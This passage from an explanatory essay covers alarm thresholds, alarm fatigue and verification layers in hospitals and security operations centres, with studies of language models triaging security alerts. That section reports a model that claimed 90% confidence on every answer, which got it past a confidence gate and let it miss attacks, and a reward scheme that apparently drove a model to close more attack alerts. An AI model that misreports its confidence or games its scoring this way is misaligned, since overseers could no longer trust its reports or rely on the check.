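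But checking all 10,094 alarms would take about 841 hours. If the million events arrive in one day, that would take 105 people working eight-hour shifts. An analyst working alone can check 96 alarms in a shift and will find, on average, slightly fewer than one of the 95 incidents that raised an alarm. Nearly all of the alarms will go unanswered, even though each is worth checking. Calling that complacency would be unfair, and training the analyst to take alarms more seriously wouldn't help.

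The person who answers an alarm also often isn't the one who suffers most if nobody does. A nurse who checks a false alarm immediately loses time with another patient, while an unanswered alarm is unlikely to harm a patient on any one occasion. Ignoring the alarm can therefore be reasonable for the nurse, given their other duties, and still be bad for patients as a whole.

When operators have to ignore some alarms, choosing them at random misses many incidents they could have caught. Suppose the analyst's team answers a random 10% of the alarms in the million-event example. They deal with about 1,000 false alarms and catch 9 or 10 incidents. If they instead raise the detector's threshold until its false alarm rate is 0.1%, they deal with about the same number of false alarms but catch 81 incidents. Raising the threshold removes the least suspicious events first, while an operator who can't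 tell the alarms apart ignores strong and weak ones alike. Controllers who can see the aircraft don't have this problem because they can tell which alerts to ignore.

People can also keep mistrusting alarms after the alarms improve. The participants in the simulated plant knew the exact precision because the researchers had told them, but few operators are told. The rest have to learn it from the alarms they answer, so someone who no longer answers any won't find out that a software update has made them more accurate.

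Manzey and colleagues draw two conclusions about alarms that operators can't check. If more than half of the alarms are real, operators will respond to nearly all of them, so designers might as well automate the response. If most are false and a miss would be disastrous, the organisation should require operators to respond to every alarm, as airlines do with cockpit collision warnings. Pilots can follow this rule because they rarely receive such a warning and can respond to it in seconds, but an analyst with 841 hours of alarms to get through could not.

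## Where should the threshold be set?

In the million-event example, an analyst has 841 hours of alarms to check because the detector flags 1% of harmless events. A stricter threshold would cut that workload but miss more incidents. If staff answer every alarm, the best threshold depends on how well the detector separates incidents from harmless events, how rare incidents are, and how bad a false alarm and a miss each are. If staff ignore some alarms or run out of time to check them, they can catch more incidents with a strict threshold than with a sensitive one, even though the detector itself misses more.

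### The cost rule

Suppose a detector puts the probability that an event is a real incident at *p*. A false alarm costs $C_F$, a miss costs $C_M$, and correct decisions cost nothing. Raising an alarm is a mistake only if the event is harmless, so the expected cost of an alarm is $(1-p)\,C_F$. Staying silent is a mistake only if the event is real, so the expected cost of silence is $p\,C_M$. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

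$$p\,C_M > (1-p)\,C_F, \quad\text{which is the same as}\quad p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}$$

If a missed incident is as bad as a false alarm, the detector should raise an alarm only when an incident is more likely than not. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the detector should raise an alarm whenever the probability of an incident is above 1%, even though an event just above that threshold is almost certainly harmless.

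*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a more general version in which correct decisions can also have costs. $C_F$ is then how much worse an alarm is than silence when nothing is happening, and $C_M$ is how much worse silence is than an alarm when there is an incident. With these definitions, the rule matches the earlier condition for when an operator should answer an alarm. But an operator who can't tell alarms apart can only judge the probability that one is real from the precision, which is an average over all alarms, while the detector has a score for each event. An event that barely crosses the threshold is much less likely to be real than the average alarm.

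The costs can also differ from one event to the next. In Elkan's example, a bank loses the whole amount if it approves a fraudulent card payment and earns 2% of the amount if it approves a legitimate one. Refusing a legitimate payment costs $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $10 payment if the probability of fraud is above about 40%, but a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4%.

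When one score is used for several decisions, each may need its own threshold. CREATE (2022), a research centre at the University of Southern California, describes algorithms that score people to decide whether to search them more thoroughly at an airport or put them on a no-fly list. A needless search delays a passenger by some minutes, while a mistaken ban stops them from flying at all, so a ban should require a much higher probability that the person is a threat.

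### Rare incidents need stronger evidence

Many detectors produce a measurement, such as a heart rate or a vibration in a fence, and not a probability. For these it is easier to write the rule in terms of the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common a measurement is among real incidents than among harmless events. Bayes' theorem multiplies the odds of an incident before the measurement by this ratio to give the odds afterwards. If *b* is the base rate, the detector should raise an alarm when

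$$\text{likelihood ratio} > \frac{1-b}{b} \times \frac{C_F}{C_M}$$

The first fraction is the number of harmless events for every real incident, which is 9,999 in the million-event example. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, an event in that example should raise an alarm only if its measurement is at least 100 times as common among incidents as among harmless events. If half of all events were incidents, even a measurement 100 times less common among incidents would justify an alarm.

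Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, give the same formula with the benefits of correct decisions added, and trace it to 1954 work on signal detection. The likelihood ratio at a threshold equals the slope of the ROC curve there, so the formula identifies one point on the curve. We can also solve the formula for the costs that would make a given threshold best. The results below are for the detector in the million-event example, assuming bell curves of equal width.

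| False alarm rate | Hit rate | Best threshold if one miss costs as much as |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.6% | about 164,000 false alarms |
| 1% | 95% | about 2,600 false alarms |
| 0.1% | 81% | about 124 false alarms |
| 0.01% | 60% | about 10 false alarms |

Someone who sets the false alarm rate at 1% is therefore treating one miss as equal to about 2,600 false alarms, which would take about 215 hours to check at five minutes each. They may never have made that comparison. Swets and colleagues argue that every threshold implies a judgement of this kind, and that for some purposes it may be better to make the judgement explicit.

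In *The Science of Choosing the Right Decision Threshold in High-Stakes Diagnostics*, Swets (1992) complained that many important fields did not even recognise the idea of adjusting a threshold to the situation. His two examples were HIV tests and inspections of aircraft for dangerous flaws.

According to the 2000 paper, manufacturers had chosen the thresholds of the HIV tests without publishing their reasons. Two tests with about the same overall accuracy had quite different thresholds. One caught 95% of infections with a false alarm rate of 17%, and the other caught 92% with a false alarm rate of 5%. The thresholds dated from when laboratories used the tests to screen donated blood, where a false alarm wastes a pint of blood. They stayed the same when doctors began using the tests to diagnose people, and for groups whose infection rates ranged from about 30 per 100,000 among low-risk blood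 donors to 45,000 per 100,000 among visitors to methadone clinics. If the consequences of errors were the same for both groups, the likelihood ratio needed for a positive result should have fallen from about 3,000 for the donors to about 1 for the clinic visitors.

The aircraft example is worse, because the inspectors had no common threshold. In the 1970s the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases, where more than 250 technicians inspected them for cracks with ultrasound or electrical currents. The technicians' false alarm rates ranged from zero to nearly 100%. Some were also much better than others at telling cracked metal from sound metal, so a shared threshold would have fixed only part of the problem.

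These examples show that thresholds were badly chosen, but not how much a better choice would have helped. Swets and colleagues acknowledge that few studies had evaluated methods for choosing thresholds, though they mention that commercial weather forecasters had been using the formula for more than 25 years.

Default thresholds in modern software have a similar problem. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a page in the documentation for the widely used machine-learning library scikit-learn, says that the library's default threshold of 50% is most likely not the best one. By the cost rule, 50% is right only if a false alarm and a missed incident do equal harm.

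Even the probability may be wrong, because it depends on the base rate in the data used to train the detector. Suppose developers train a detector on equal numbers of incidents and harmless events, and it gives an event a 90% probability of being real, or odds of 9 to 1. In a stream with 9,999 harmless events for every incident, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 9,999, or a probability of about 0.09%. Elkan proves a general formula for this correction, which holds if incidents and harmless events each look the same as they did in training. Kaivanto and Steel (2019), writing about how values should affect the evidence scientists demand, also conclude that nobody can sensibly set a threshold without information about the base rate.

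### Why engineers often choose sensitive settings

The cost rule sometimes favours a sensitive setting. In a hospital, for example, a false alarm may require only a short walk to the bedside. *Hospital Is Not the Home*, which covers monitoring patients who receive hospital care at home, points out that a false alarm there can mean waking the patient or sending a paramedic. The same heart monitor should therefore be set to be less sensitive in a patient's bedroom than on a ward, unless a miss at home is also much more harmful.

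According to *Correlating data from different sensors to increase the positive predictive value*, concern about legal liability has historically been one of the motives for making medical alarms highly sensitive. A family can sue over an alarm that never sounded, but hardly anyone sues over the staff time lost to false alarms. Because the manufacturer is liable for misses while the hospital has to deal with false alarms, the manufacturer's best threshold is lower than the one that would be best for the hospital and its patients together.

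Buyers can make false alarms more common by specifying only a high hit rate, which manufacturers can easily meet by lowering the threshold. Swets and colleagues report that buyers of cockpit warning systems commonly did this, and that manufacturers were willing to comply. They also cite an estimate that a detector of plastic explosives in luggage, with a hit rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 5%, would have raised 5 million false alarms for every real bomb in normal use.

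In *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*, Cazares (2017) blames part of the problem on the measures people use. Developers judge a system by its hit rate and false alarm rate, while operators experience its precision, the share of alarms that are real. An imaginary cargo scanner in the article has a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%, which would please its developer, but its precision is only 15%.

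### Adding the operator

The cost rule assumes that every alarm leads to action. If the operator acts only when the detector raises an alarm, the share of incidents that the whole system catches is

$$\text{effective detection} = \text{hit rate} \times \text{probability of a response to a real alarm}$$

Cazares recounts that in 1987 an Iraqi jet attacked an American warship off Bahrain and killed 37 sailors. The ship's radar warning system detected the jet and flashed a warning sign, but the operator was looking away. Somebody had switched off the audible alarm because its frequent beeps bothered him.

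Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed the detector and its operator as a single system. In their model, each receives a noisy signal about what is happening, and the two signals are partly correlated. When the detector alerts the operator, the operator can check the data and confirm or reject the alarm. Designers usually choose the threshold that gives the detector the best balance of hits and false alarms on its own. Sorkin and Woods showed that this threshold does not give the best performance for the two together, and that taking the operator's workload into account when choosing it can greatly improve performance.

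A person who looks at the same data as the detector is likely to make the same mistakes. *Effects of correlation and response bias in alerted monitor displays* describes an experiment in which people and an automated alarm monitored information that was identical, partly shared or independent. The more information they shared, the worse they did together at telling normal from abnormal states, and the alarm's benefits did not always outweigh its drawbacks.

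Comparing two settings in the million-event example shows the size of the operator's effect. The sensitive setting, used so far, has a hit rate of 95%, a false alarm rate of 1% and a precision of 0.9%. The strict setting has a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 0.01%. It raises 80 correct alarms and about 100 false ones, so its precision is about 44%.

If the bell curves for real incidents and harmless events were equally wide, the same detector would catch only 60% of real incidents at that false alarm rate. One detector can have both settings if real incidents vary more than harmless events, so that their curve is about 1.7 times as wide. That is plausible for incidents such as network attacks, since some are blatant and others well hidden, but it is an assumption.

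If staff answer every alarm, the sensitive setting catches 15 more incidents and raises about 9,900 more false alarms, or about 660 for each extra incident caught. The sensitive setting is therefore the better of the two if one missed incident does more harm than 660 false alarms.

If staff don't answer every alarm, the sensitive setting catches more incidents only when

$$95 \times R_{\text{sensitive}} > 80 \times R_{\text{strict}}, \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{R_{\text{sensitive}}}{R_{\text{strict}}} > 84\%$$

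where *R* is the probability of a response to a real alarm. If staff answer every alarm at the strict setting, they have to answer more than 84% of real alarms at the sensitive one, where fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real.

That seems unlikely if they can't tell which alarms are real. Most of Bliss's students answered alarms about as often as the alarms proved true. Staff who did the same would catch about 36 incidents with the strict setting and about 1 with the sensitive setting. Even with the lower hit rate of 60% and its precision of 37.5%, they would catch about 22. No experiment described so far has tested alarms that are real less than 1% of the time, so these numbers are only an illustration.

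A stricter threshold may not be needed when staff can recognise real alarms. The Philadelphia nurses reached patients with critical alarms in about a minute on average, although more than 99% of all alarms were not critical. The formula depends on how often people respond to *real* alarms, which can be high even when they rightly ignore most of the others. A hospital that measured only the overall response rate could wrongly conclude that it needs a stricter threshold.

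### When staff can check only some alarms

Even perfectly conscientious staff have limited time. Suppose a team can check 500 alarms a day, which takes about five analysts at five minutes per alarm, and that a check always reveals whether an alarm is real.

With the sensitive setting, the team has 10,094 alarms, of which 95 are real. If it picks 500 at random to check, it can expect to find about 5 incidents. With the strict setting, it can check all 180 alarms in 15 hours and find 80 incidents. The team therefore finds far more incidents with the strict setting, although the detector misses four times as many. This conclusion doesn't depend on the assumption about the bell curves, since the team would still find 60 incidents if the strict setting's hit rate were only 60%.

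But this comparison understates how well the sensitive setting can perform, because it assumes that the team picks alarms at random. If the detector gives each alarm a score, the team can start with the most suspicious. The first 180 alarms are then the ones the strict setting would have raised, and the team still has time for another 320. With the wider curve for incidents, the top 500 alarms contain about 85 incidents.

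| Setting and order of checking | Alarms raised | Alarms checked | Incidents found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive, random order | 10,094 | 500 | about 5 |
| Strict, all alarms | 180 | 180 | 80 |
| Sensitive, most suspicious first | 10,094 | 500 | about 85 |

Most of the harm done by the sensitive setting therefore comes from discarding the detector's scores, which often contain much more information than a plain alarm. Once the team ranks its alarms by score, the detector's threshold hardly matters, provided it is low enough to produce as many alarms as the team can check. In effect, the threshold is then the score of the last alarm the team has time to check.

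The ranking also shows whether the team is large enough. The 500th alarm has just under a 1% chance of being real, so checking one more is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 114 times as bad as a false alarm. An organisation that considers a miss thousands of times as bad should hire more analysts, because lowering the threshold with the current team would only produce more alarms that nobody reads.

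Ranking events doesn't require accurate probabilities. Elkan notes that naive Bayes classifiers, a simple and common type of detector, tend to give probabilities that are too extreme but still put events in roughly the right order. A coarse ranking may also be useful. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk report in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* that operators can make more accurate decisions with three-level alarm systems, which show how likely an alarm is to be real, than with systems that are only on or off.

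Ranking works less well when alarms need an immediate response. A security team may be able to sort a day's alarms before starting, but a nurse can't wait until the end of a shift to learn which alarm was most serious. For urgent alarms, the nearest equivalent to ranking is a threshold that lets through about as many alarms as staff can handle, while leaving some spare time for busy periods. *Hospital Is Not the Home* similarly recommends that a monitoring service consider its capacity to respond when it sets its alarms.

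If the detector always gives a new kind of attack a low score, the attack will never reach the top of the list, and the team will miss it every day, just as it would with a strict threshold. The team could use a few of the 500 checks on random low-ranked alarms to have some chance of noticing such an attack. It would miss few real incidents by doing so, since the last alarms it would otherwise check are rarely real.

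### Uncertain costs and base rates

People often can't say how bad a miss is, or don't want to. Swets and colleagues ask how many harmless people a hospital should detain to avoid releasing one patient who turns out to be violent, and note that no court has answered with a number. When people do give numbers, the numbers can differ widely. In a survey of medical directors of AIDS testing centres, a quarter would discuss reduced life expectancy with a patient whose probability of infection was above 15%, while half would wait until it was at least 95%. If these thresholds reflect the relative harm of the two errors, the first group treats staying silent with an infected patient as nearly 6 times worse than alarming a healthy one, and the second treats alarming a healthy patient as at least 19 times worse than staying silent with an infected one.

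Even a rough estimate of how much worse a miss is than a false alarm helps to set the threshold. Suppose a security team is sure only that a miss is as bad as somewhere between 100 and 3,000 false alarms. For the detector in the million-event example, that estimate rules out false alarm rates of 10% and 0.01%, and leaves a range from about 0.1% to about 1%.

An error in the base rate matters just as much, because the formula multiplies the two ratios. If incidents are ten times rarer than the team believes, the best threshold shifts as it would if a miss did a tenth as much harm. Base rates are hard to measure because a team knows mostly about the incidents it has caught. Checking silent events at random doesn't help much. At the strict setting, there are 20 incidents among 999,820 silent events, so a random sample of 1,000 has a 2% chance of including one.

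The rule also assumes that an incident missed at first is never caught. *Correlating data from different sensors* points out that a stricter threshold on a patient's monitor would alert staff later in the patient's decline. If the patient keeps getting worse, the alarm will still sound. The delay may do little harm if the patient has a slow infection, but it may be fatal if their heart has stopped.

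### Adversaries

Security alarms differ from heart monitors because thieves and hackers try to avoid detection. An attacker who knows the threshold can stay just below it, for example by copying files slowly enough to look like an ordinary employee. The hit rate measured on past attacks will then be higher than the hit rate on new ones. The base rate may also change, since a threshold that makes attacks easier to hide can attract more of them. A team can make it riskier to stay just below the threshold by randomly checking some of the events there.

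Attackers can also trigger false alarms on purpose. Someone who wants to break into a warehouse could shake its fence every night for a week. By then, the guards may be slow to respond or may have made the sensor less sensitive.

In a computer network, an attacker could do the same thing in minutes by sending harmless traffic that matches the patterns the detector looks for. Suppose the team with 500 checks uses the strict setting, and an attacker adds 5,000 decoys to its 180 alarms. If the decoys look just like real attacks, the team's chance of checking each real alarm drops from 100% to about 10%. Ranking the alarms won't help, because the decoys score as highly as the attack they are meant to hide. The attacker now controls how many false alarms the detector raises, even though the detector is as sensitive as before.

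Decoys are risky for the attacker, because a sudden burst of alarms is suspicious. If most of the alarms come from one source, the team can group and investigate them as a single incident. The team should also be wary of raising the threshold during the burst, since that may be what the attacker wants. The warehouse guards have a harder problem, because wind could also set off the fence alarms for a week, and they may need a camera or a patrol to find the cause.

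## How do verification layers filter alarms before escalation?

A verification layer is a second check that an alarm must pass before anyone escalates it. The check can be a person, an AI model, or a camera that shows warehouse guards why their fence is shaking. A good check removes most false alarms without changing the detector's threshold. But every check also dismisses some real incidents, and its value depends mostly on whether it uses evidence that the detector didn't have.

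### A second check on the million-event example

The detector in the million-event example raises 10,094 alarms, of which 95 are real. Suppose a second check examines each alarm. It has a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 2%, and its mistakes are unrelated to the detector's. If $H_1$ and $F_1$ are the detector's hit and false alarm rates, and $H_2$ and $F_2$ are the check's, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,H_1 H_2}{b\,H_1 H_2 + (1-b)\,F_1 F_2}$$

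The check passes an average of 85.5 of the 95 real alarms and about 200 of the 9,999 false ones. Precision rises from 0.9% to about 30%, and analysts need about 24 hours to review the alarms instead of 841. But missed incidents rise from 5 to 14.5. The check removes about 1,030 false alarms for every additional incident it misses, so if staff could answer every alarm, it would be worth using only if a miss is less than about 1,030 times as bad as a false alarm.

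A stricter threshold could also cut the false alarms to 200, but the detector alone would then catch only 67% of incidents, assuming its scores for incidents and non-incidents follow bell curves of equal width. The detector and the check together catch 85.5% because the check adds new evidence.

The 2% is probably too optimistic. A developer would usually measure it on ordinary harmless events, but the harmless events that reach the check are ones the detector has already wrongly flagged. For example, a nightly backup can look like data theft in network logs, so a check that reads the same logs may make the same mistake. If the check wrongly confirms 20% of the detector's false alarms, about 2,000 get through and precision is only about 4%.

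More checks of the same kind don't help. A third layer that reads the same logs lets through the same 2,000 false alarms and filters out another tenth of the real incidents.

| Checks after the detector | False alarms left | Incidents left, of 100 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,999 | 95 | 0.9% |
| One, with unrelated mistakes | 200 | 85.5 | 30% |
| One, fooled by 20% of the false alarms | 2,000 | 85.5 | 4.1% |
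| Two, both fooled by the same 20% | 2,000 | 77 | 3.7% |
| Two, with unrelated mistakes | 4 | 77 | 95% |

Mistakes that the detector and the check share do less harm when they concern real incidents, because the check adds no misses when it fails on incidents the detector has already missed. With one check, total misses range from 10 to 15, depending on how much the two sets of misses overlap.

### Two sensors that must agree

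Suppose two sensors monitor the million events, each with a hit rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 1%, and their mistakes are unrelated. If an alarm sounds only when both trigger, they catch about 90 incidents and raise about 100 false alarms, for a precision of 47%. If either sensor can set off the alarm, they catch nearly all of the incidents but raise about 19,900 false alarms.

Sensors used to verify each other's alarms should respond to different things. Wind shakes a fence but doesn't warm it, so a vibration sensor and a heat camera will rarely give the same false alarm. If both are vibration sensors, every storm will set off both. Missile warning operators apply the same principle when they compare infrared satellite data with radar data.

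Requiring two sensors to agree helps only if an incident leaves traces that both can detect. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested this in a simulated company network modelled on Google's. The software added up weak signals about each person, device and account, and one version also passed part of the suspicion on to whatever was linked to them. With ten false alarms allowed per day, passing suspicion along these links raised the share of attacks caught from 62% to 81% for attacks that crossed several layers of the network, but only from 63% to 66% for attacks within a single layer. Canale therefore recommends sending rare, severe signals straight to analysts without waiting for a second signal. The simulation probably overstates the method's benefit, since it logs every layer and, by default, supplies all the records needed to link them.

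### Graded alarms

A graded alarm shows how likely it is to be real. In the million-event example, thresholds with false alarm rates of 0.1% and 0.01% could divide the detector's scores into three levels.

| Level | Real alarms | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60 | about 100 | 37.5% |
| Medium | 21 | about 900 | 2.3% |
| Low | 14 | about 9,000 | 0.16% |

Grading alarms helps to decide which ones should get a second check, but it can't replace that check because it adds no new evidence. A team might have a person look at every alarm graded high immediately and leave those graded low to an automatic check.

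Operators who don't trust plain alarms tend to ignore them or lose time checking them all, as Wiczorek and Manzey note in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*. Graded alarms seem to help. In experiments by Bustamante, Bliss and others, people using them answered more of the real alarms and fewer of the false ones, particularly when busy.

Likelihood alarms may help less when operators can check whether an alarm is real. *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information* reports two experiments in which operators could check, and no advantage over plain alarms when checking became more demanding. Adding levels may not help either. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019) compared three levels with four because they suspected that people might simplify a four-level system by treating some levels alike.

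In computer security, some evidence suggests that a better method of grading alerts separates real ones from false ones much more reliably. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Henze (2026) ranked alerts by accumulated risk instead of by the severity labels security tools assign. Averaged over eight datasets, the best combinations of risk rules ranked a real alert above a false one 92% of the time, compared with 72% for severity labels. Henze created or extended six of the datasets, and the test did not measure how analysts used the rankings.

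### A remote team that screens alarms

At the Cleveland Clinic, an off-site team watches the heart monitors of patients who are not in intensive care. According to The Hospitalist, the team also has cameras and readings of blood pressure and breathing. It dismisses unimportant alarms and asks ward staff to act when necessary. A second check needs independent evidence like this. For example, a camera can show that a patient with an apparently dangerous heart rhythm is brushing their teeth.

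Cantillon and colleagues reported on the team's first 13 months in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2016. According to Cardiovascular Business, the team received monitoring orders for 99,048 patients and sent 410,534 notifications to 61 nursing units, or about four per patient and 17 per unit per day. Among patients whose heart rate or rhythm changed within the hour before an emergency team was called, the remote team detected the change in 79% and missed it in the other 21%.

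These numbers don't measure how much the screening itself helped. Nurses might have caught many of the same changes from the monitors on the ward, and without a count of the alarms the team dismissed, nobody can tell how many false alarms the nurses were spared. The hospital also tightened its criteria for which patients to monitor, according to Cleveland Clinic's *Centralized cardiac telemetry monitoring slashes alarm fatigue saves lives*, so any improvement could come from either change.

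Cleveland Clinic's *Outside interest mounts, new algorithm promises scalability* gives a 93% survival rate for cardiac arrests in which the remote team alerted the emergency team directly. In the *JAMA* paper, this figure is the share of patients whose circulation returned (25 of 27), whether or not they later left hospital alive. It is therefore not comparable with the American Heart Association's figure, cited by The Hospitalist, that fewer than one in four adults survived a cardiac arrest in hospital in 2013.

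### Language models that triage security alerts

In many security centres, junior analysts close most alerts and escalate the rest to senior colleagues. Researchers and vendors are now testing language models in the junior role, and AI companies use a similar arrangement when a misuse classifier that takes little compute selects what a more thorough one examines. An alert that the first tier closes may never be looked at again, so how many real incidents it dismisses matters at least as much as how many false alarms it removes.

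Models can distinguish real alerts from false ones well when they have the relevant evidence. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on alerts that came with a recording of the network traffic. On one set, Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught all 50 real alerts and cleared 46 of 50 false ones. On a smaller set, GPT-5 caught 4 of 5 real alerts.

In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, only the alert and tools for searching the logs. They tried five common ways of organising the model's work on 1,247 alerts from a simulated company, 225 of them from attacks. The best method dismissed 91 of the attack alerts, and the worst dismissed 158.

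Many of these mistakes followed searches that found nothing. One method dismissed 99% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, but only 30% when at least one search found something. The models often treated an empty result as a sign that the alert was harmless, when it may only mean that the model searched for the wrong thing.

Asking the model to review its own decisions made them less accurate overall. One review procedure corrected 16 decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong, and another corrected 25 but made 132 wrong. In the first procedure, the model made 74 of the 95 changes without seeing any new records, so it was mostly reinterpreting what it had already read. This is another example of the problem with a second check that isn't independent of the first.

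Even separate attempts made many of the same mistakes. All five methods missed the same 26 attacks, compared with about 9 if their mistakes had been unrelated and their miss rates unchanged. Escalating every alert that at least one method escalated would have caught 199 attacks but raised 143 false alarms. The best single method caught 134 attacks with about one false alarm.

Tsegai and colleagues then designed AIDA, a system in which one copy of the model investigates and proposes a decision, another challenges that decision without seeing the first copy's reasoning, and a third judges. The system can dismiss an alert only if it has found positive evidence of harmless activity or has searched thoroughly enough. AIDA dismissed 7 of the 225 attack alerts and escalated 12 of the 1,022 harmless ones.

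The reduction in misses must have come from the investigation itself rather than the challenger and the judge, because the judge overturned only 31 proposals, all of them false alarms. The benchmark is also easier than it looks. Two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones, so a filter that escalated everything from those two rules would have beaten AIDA, though someone would have had to know the pattern beforehand. In a second scenario with more varied attacks, AIDA caught 19 of 20 with 2 false alarms, which is encouraging, but the sample is small.

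Canale also measured how many detected attacks a model dismisses when it reviews a detector's alerts. In one two-day simulation, the detector found 39 attacks and raised about 33 false alarms a day. Google's Gemini 4 cut the false alarms to about 3 a day but closed every alert for 12 of the attacks. A cheaper Gemini model did the same for 17. Canale then restricted which alerts the model could close. Alerts above a fixed risk score always went to analysts, and the model could close the others only if it reported at least 90% confidence.

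In three simulations with this policy and a better detector feeding the model, 102 of the 127 detected attacks reached analysts regardless of the model's decisions, and Gemini 4 missed none of the other 25. It closed 109 alerts that showed part of an attack, but another alert from each of those attacks reached analysts. In three new simulations, the model missed four attacks. Canale attributes the perfect result to the first three simulations rather than to the system.

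| System | Real incidents or alerts dismissed | False alarms passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Jajodia and colleagues | 0 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Amazon's agent, *SIR-Bench* | 14 of 475 (3%) | 85 of 319 (27%) |
| GPT-4.1, best simple method, Tsegai and colleagues | 91 of 225 (40%) | about 1 of 1,022 |
| GPT-4.1 with AIDA, Tsegai and colleagues | 7 of 225 (3%) | 12 of 1,022 (1%) |
| Gemini 4 without the policy, Canale | 12 of 39 (31%) | about 10% |

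The tests differ too much to rank the systems, but differences in the false alarm column still matter a great deal when incidents are rare. If their rates carried over to the million-event example, AIDA and Amazon's agent would each keep about 92 of the 95 real alarms. AIDA would also pass on about 120 false alarms, for a precision of 44%, while Amazon's agent would pass on about 2,660, for a precision of 3%.

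In *SIR-Bench*, Amazon Web Services tested its own agent and estimated from operational data that experienced human analysts catch roughly 85–90% of real incidents and reject 70–80% of false alarms. By those estimates, the agent would be better than people at catching incidents and about as good at rejecting false alarms, but no analysts worked through the same cases.

Some evaluations are negative. *CT0* (2026) tested a cybersecurity model that could choose about a quarter of all groups of alerts for review. It kept 6% of the groups that contained attacks, compared with about 25% for random selection and 42% for a rule that only counted alerts. The model received only the alerts' names and rough counts, so it had little evidence.

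Verification layers can also miss types of attack that were absent from their training. In *Escalate or Close*, Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026) trained small models to screen web requests, leaving out one type of attack at a time. One model escalated nearly all attempts to reach files outside a website's public folders when its training included such attacks, but only 50% to 81% when it didn't, depending on the training run. Two commercial models escalated at least 97.6% of every type, though their undisclosed training data may have included these public attacks. All the models could escalate up to 5% of harmless requests, which would be about 50,000 in the million-event example, so the next tier would need a good filter of its own.

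*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 87 core studies of alert screening and found that only a small number had evidence from working security centres.

### What to do when a check is inconclusive

Sometimes a check can't settle whether an alarm is real, for example because a camera image is blurred or a log is missing. Somebody has to decide in advance whether the verification layer escalates such alarms or filters them out.

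Suppose the second check in the million-event example is inconclusive for 10% of alarms, real and false alike. That leaves 9.5 real alarms and about 1,000 false ones undecided. If the team escalates them all, 86.5 incidents and about 1,180 false alarms reach the next stage. Dismissing them reduces those numbers to 77 and about 180. Because real and false alarms are equally likely to be inconclusive, about 1 in 106 of the undecided alarms is real, the same proportion as before the check. By the cost rule, escalation is the better default if a miss is more than about 105 times as bad as a false alarm.

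Whether to escalate an unclear alarm depends on what escalation leads to. Passing it to another analyst takes a few minutes, but passing it to someone who may shut down a factory could be far more expensive. A team can also keep the alarm open while it gathers more evidence, provided there is a deadline. For example, AIDA's judge can trigger another round of searching but must return a decision after the third round.

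Existing systems handle uncertain alerts differently. AIDA requires more proof to dismiss an alert than simpler alternatives did, and it made about twice as many searches before dismissing an alert as before escalating one. Canale's policy sends an alert to analysts when the model is unsure. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of AI agents that escalates an alert if any one of its checks finds a reason to. However, the system files alerts with insufficient evidence under "non-actionable", so missing evidence favours dismissal, which would help an attacker who deletes logs.

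A model's training can also contain a default that nobody chose deliberately. Canale trained a small model that gained 1 point for closing a false alarm and half a point for sending an attack to review. It lost 1 point for closing an attack and got nothing for sending a false alarm to review. With these scores, closing an alert scores higher on average whenever the probability of an attack is below 40%, which treats a miss as only 1.5 times as bad as a needless review. In all six training runs, the share of alerts about unfamiliar attacks that the model closed rose from 36% to between 43% and 86%. Canale suspects that the scoring was responsible but could not test this directly.

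### How layers fail

Checking alarms before escalating them adds delay. Wei and colleagues' system cut the false-positive rate from 24.9% to 14.2% compared with a single AI agent, but the median time per alert rose from 45 to 152 seconds. That would be too slow for a cardiac arrest, and delays build up when alarms arrive faster than they can be checked. At 152 seconds each, the 10,094 alarms would take about 427 hours to check, so clearing them within a day would require about 18 copies of the system running around the clock. The Cleveland team avoided part of the delay by calling the emergency team directly in the most urgent cases.

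The check may also be out of service, as the cameras were at the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant when intruders cut through its fences in 2012. If alarms are passed on unchecked, a team that can handle 285 a day receives 10,094. If alarms are held until the check works again, all 95 real ones wait unseen, and the day looks unusually quiet. Partial failures are harder to notice. When Canale removed the list that linked devices to their owners, false alarms rose by 64%. In another test, a small model reported 90% confidence in every answer, so the rule that let it close alerts only at high confidence never blocked it. That model missed 15 of the 25 attacks left to it.

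People and models can also rely too much on each other. A junior analyst may escalate a doubtful alarm because a senior colleague will look at it, while the senior colleague assumes that the junior one has already checked it. In the simulated chemical plant, participants skipped the check more often when more of their alarms were real. A filter that makes alarms more trustworthy could likewise lead the people after it to check less often. Separate roles don't prevent this if everyone sees the same evidence. In the only attack that AIDA missed in its second scenario, the investigator found just the original alert, and both the challenger and the judge accepted that incomplete evidence.

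Wrongly dismissed alarms are the easiest failure to overlook, because nobody has a reason to reopen them. The second check in the million-event example dismisses about 9,800 alarms a day, of which 9 or 10 are real. An auditor who reopened a random 200 would have an 18% chance of finding at least one real alarm. Finding one a day on average would require reopening about 1,030 alarms daily, which takes 86 hours at five minutes each. An audit does better if it concentrates on dismissals that were closest to the threshold or based on searches that found nothing, though it should also include some random ones.

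### Planted test alarms

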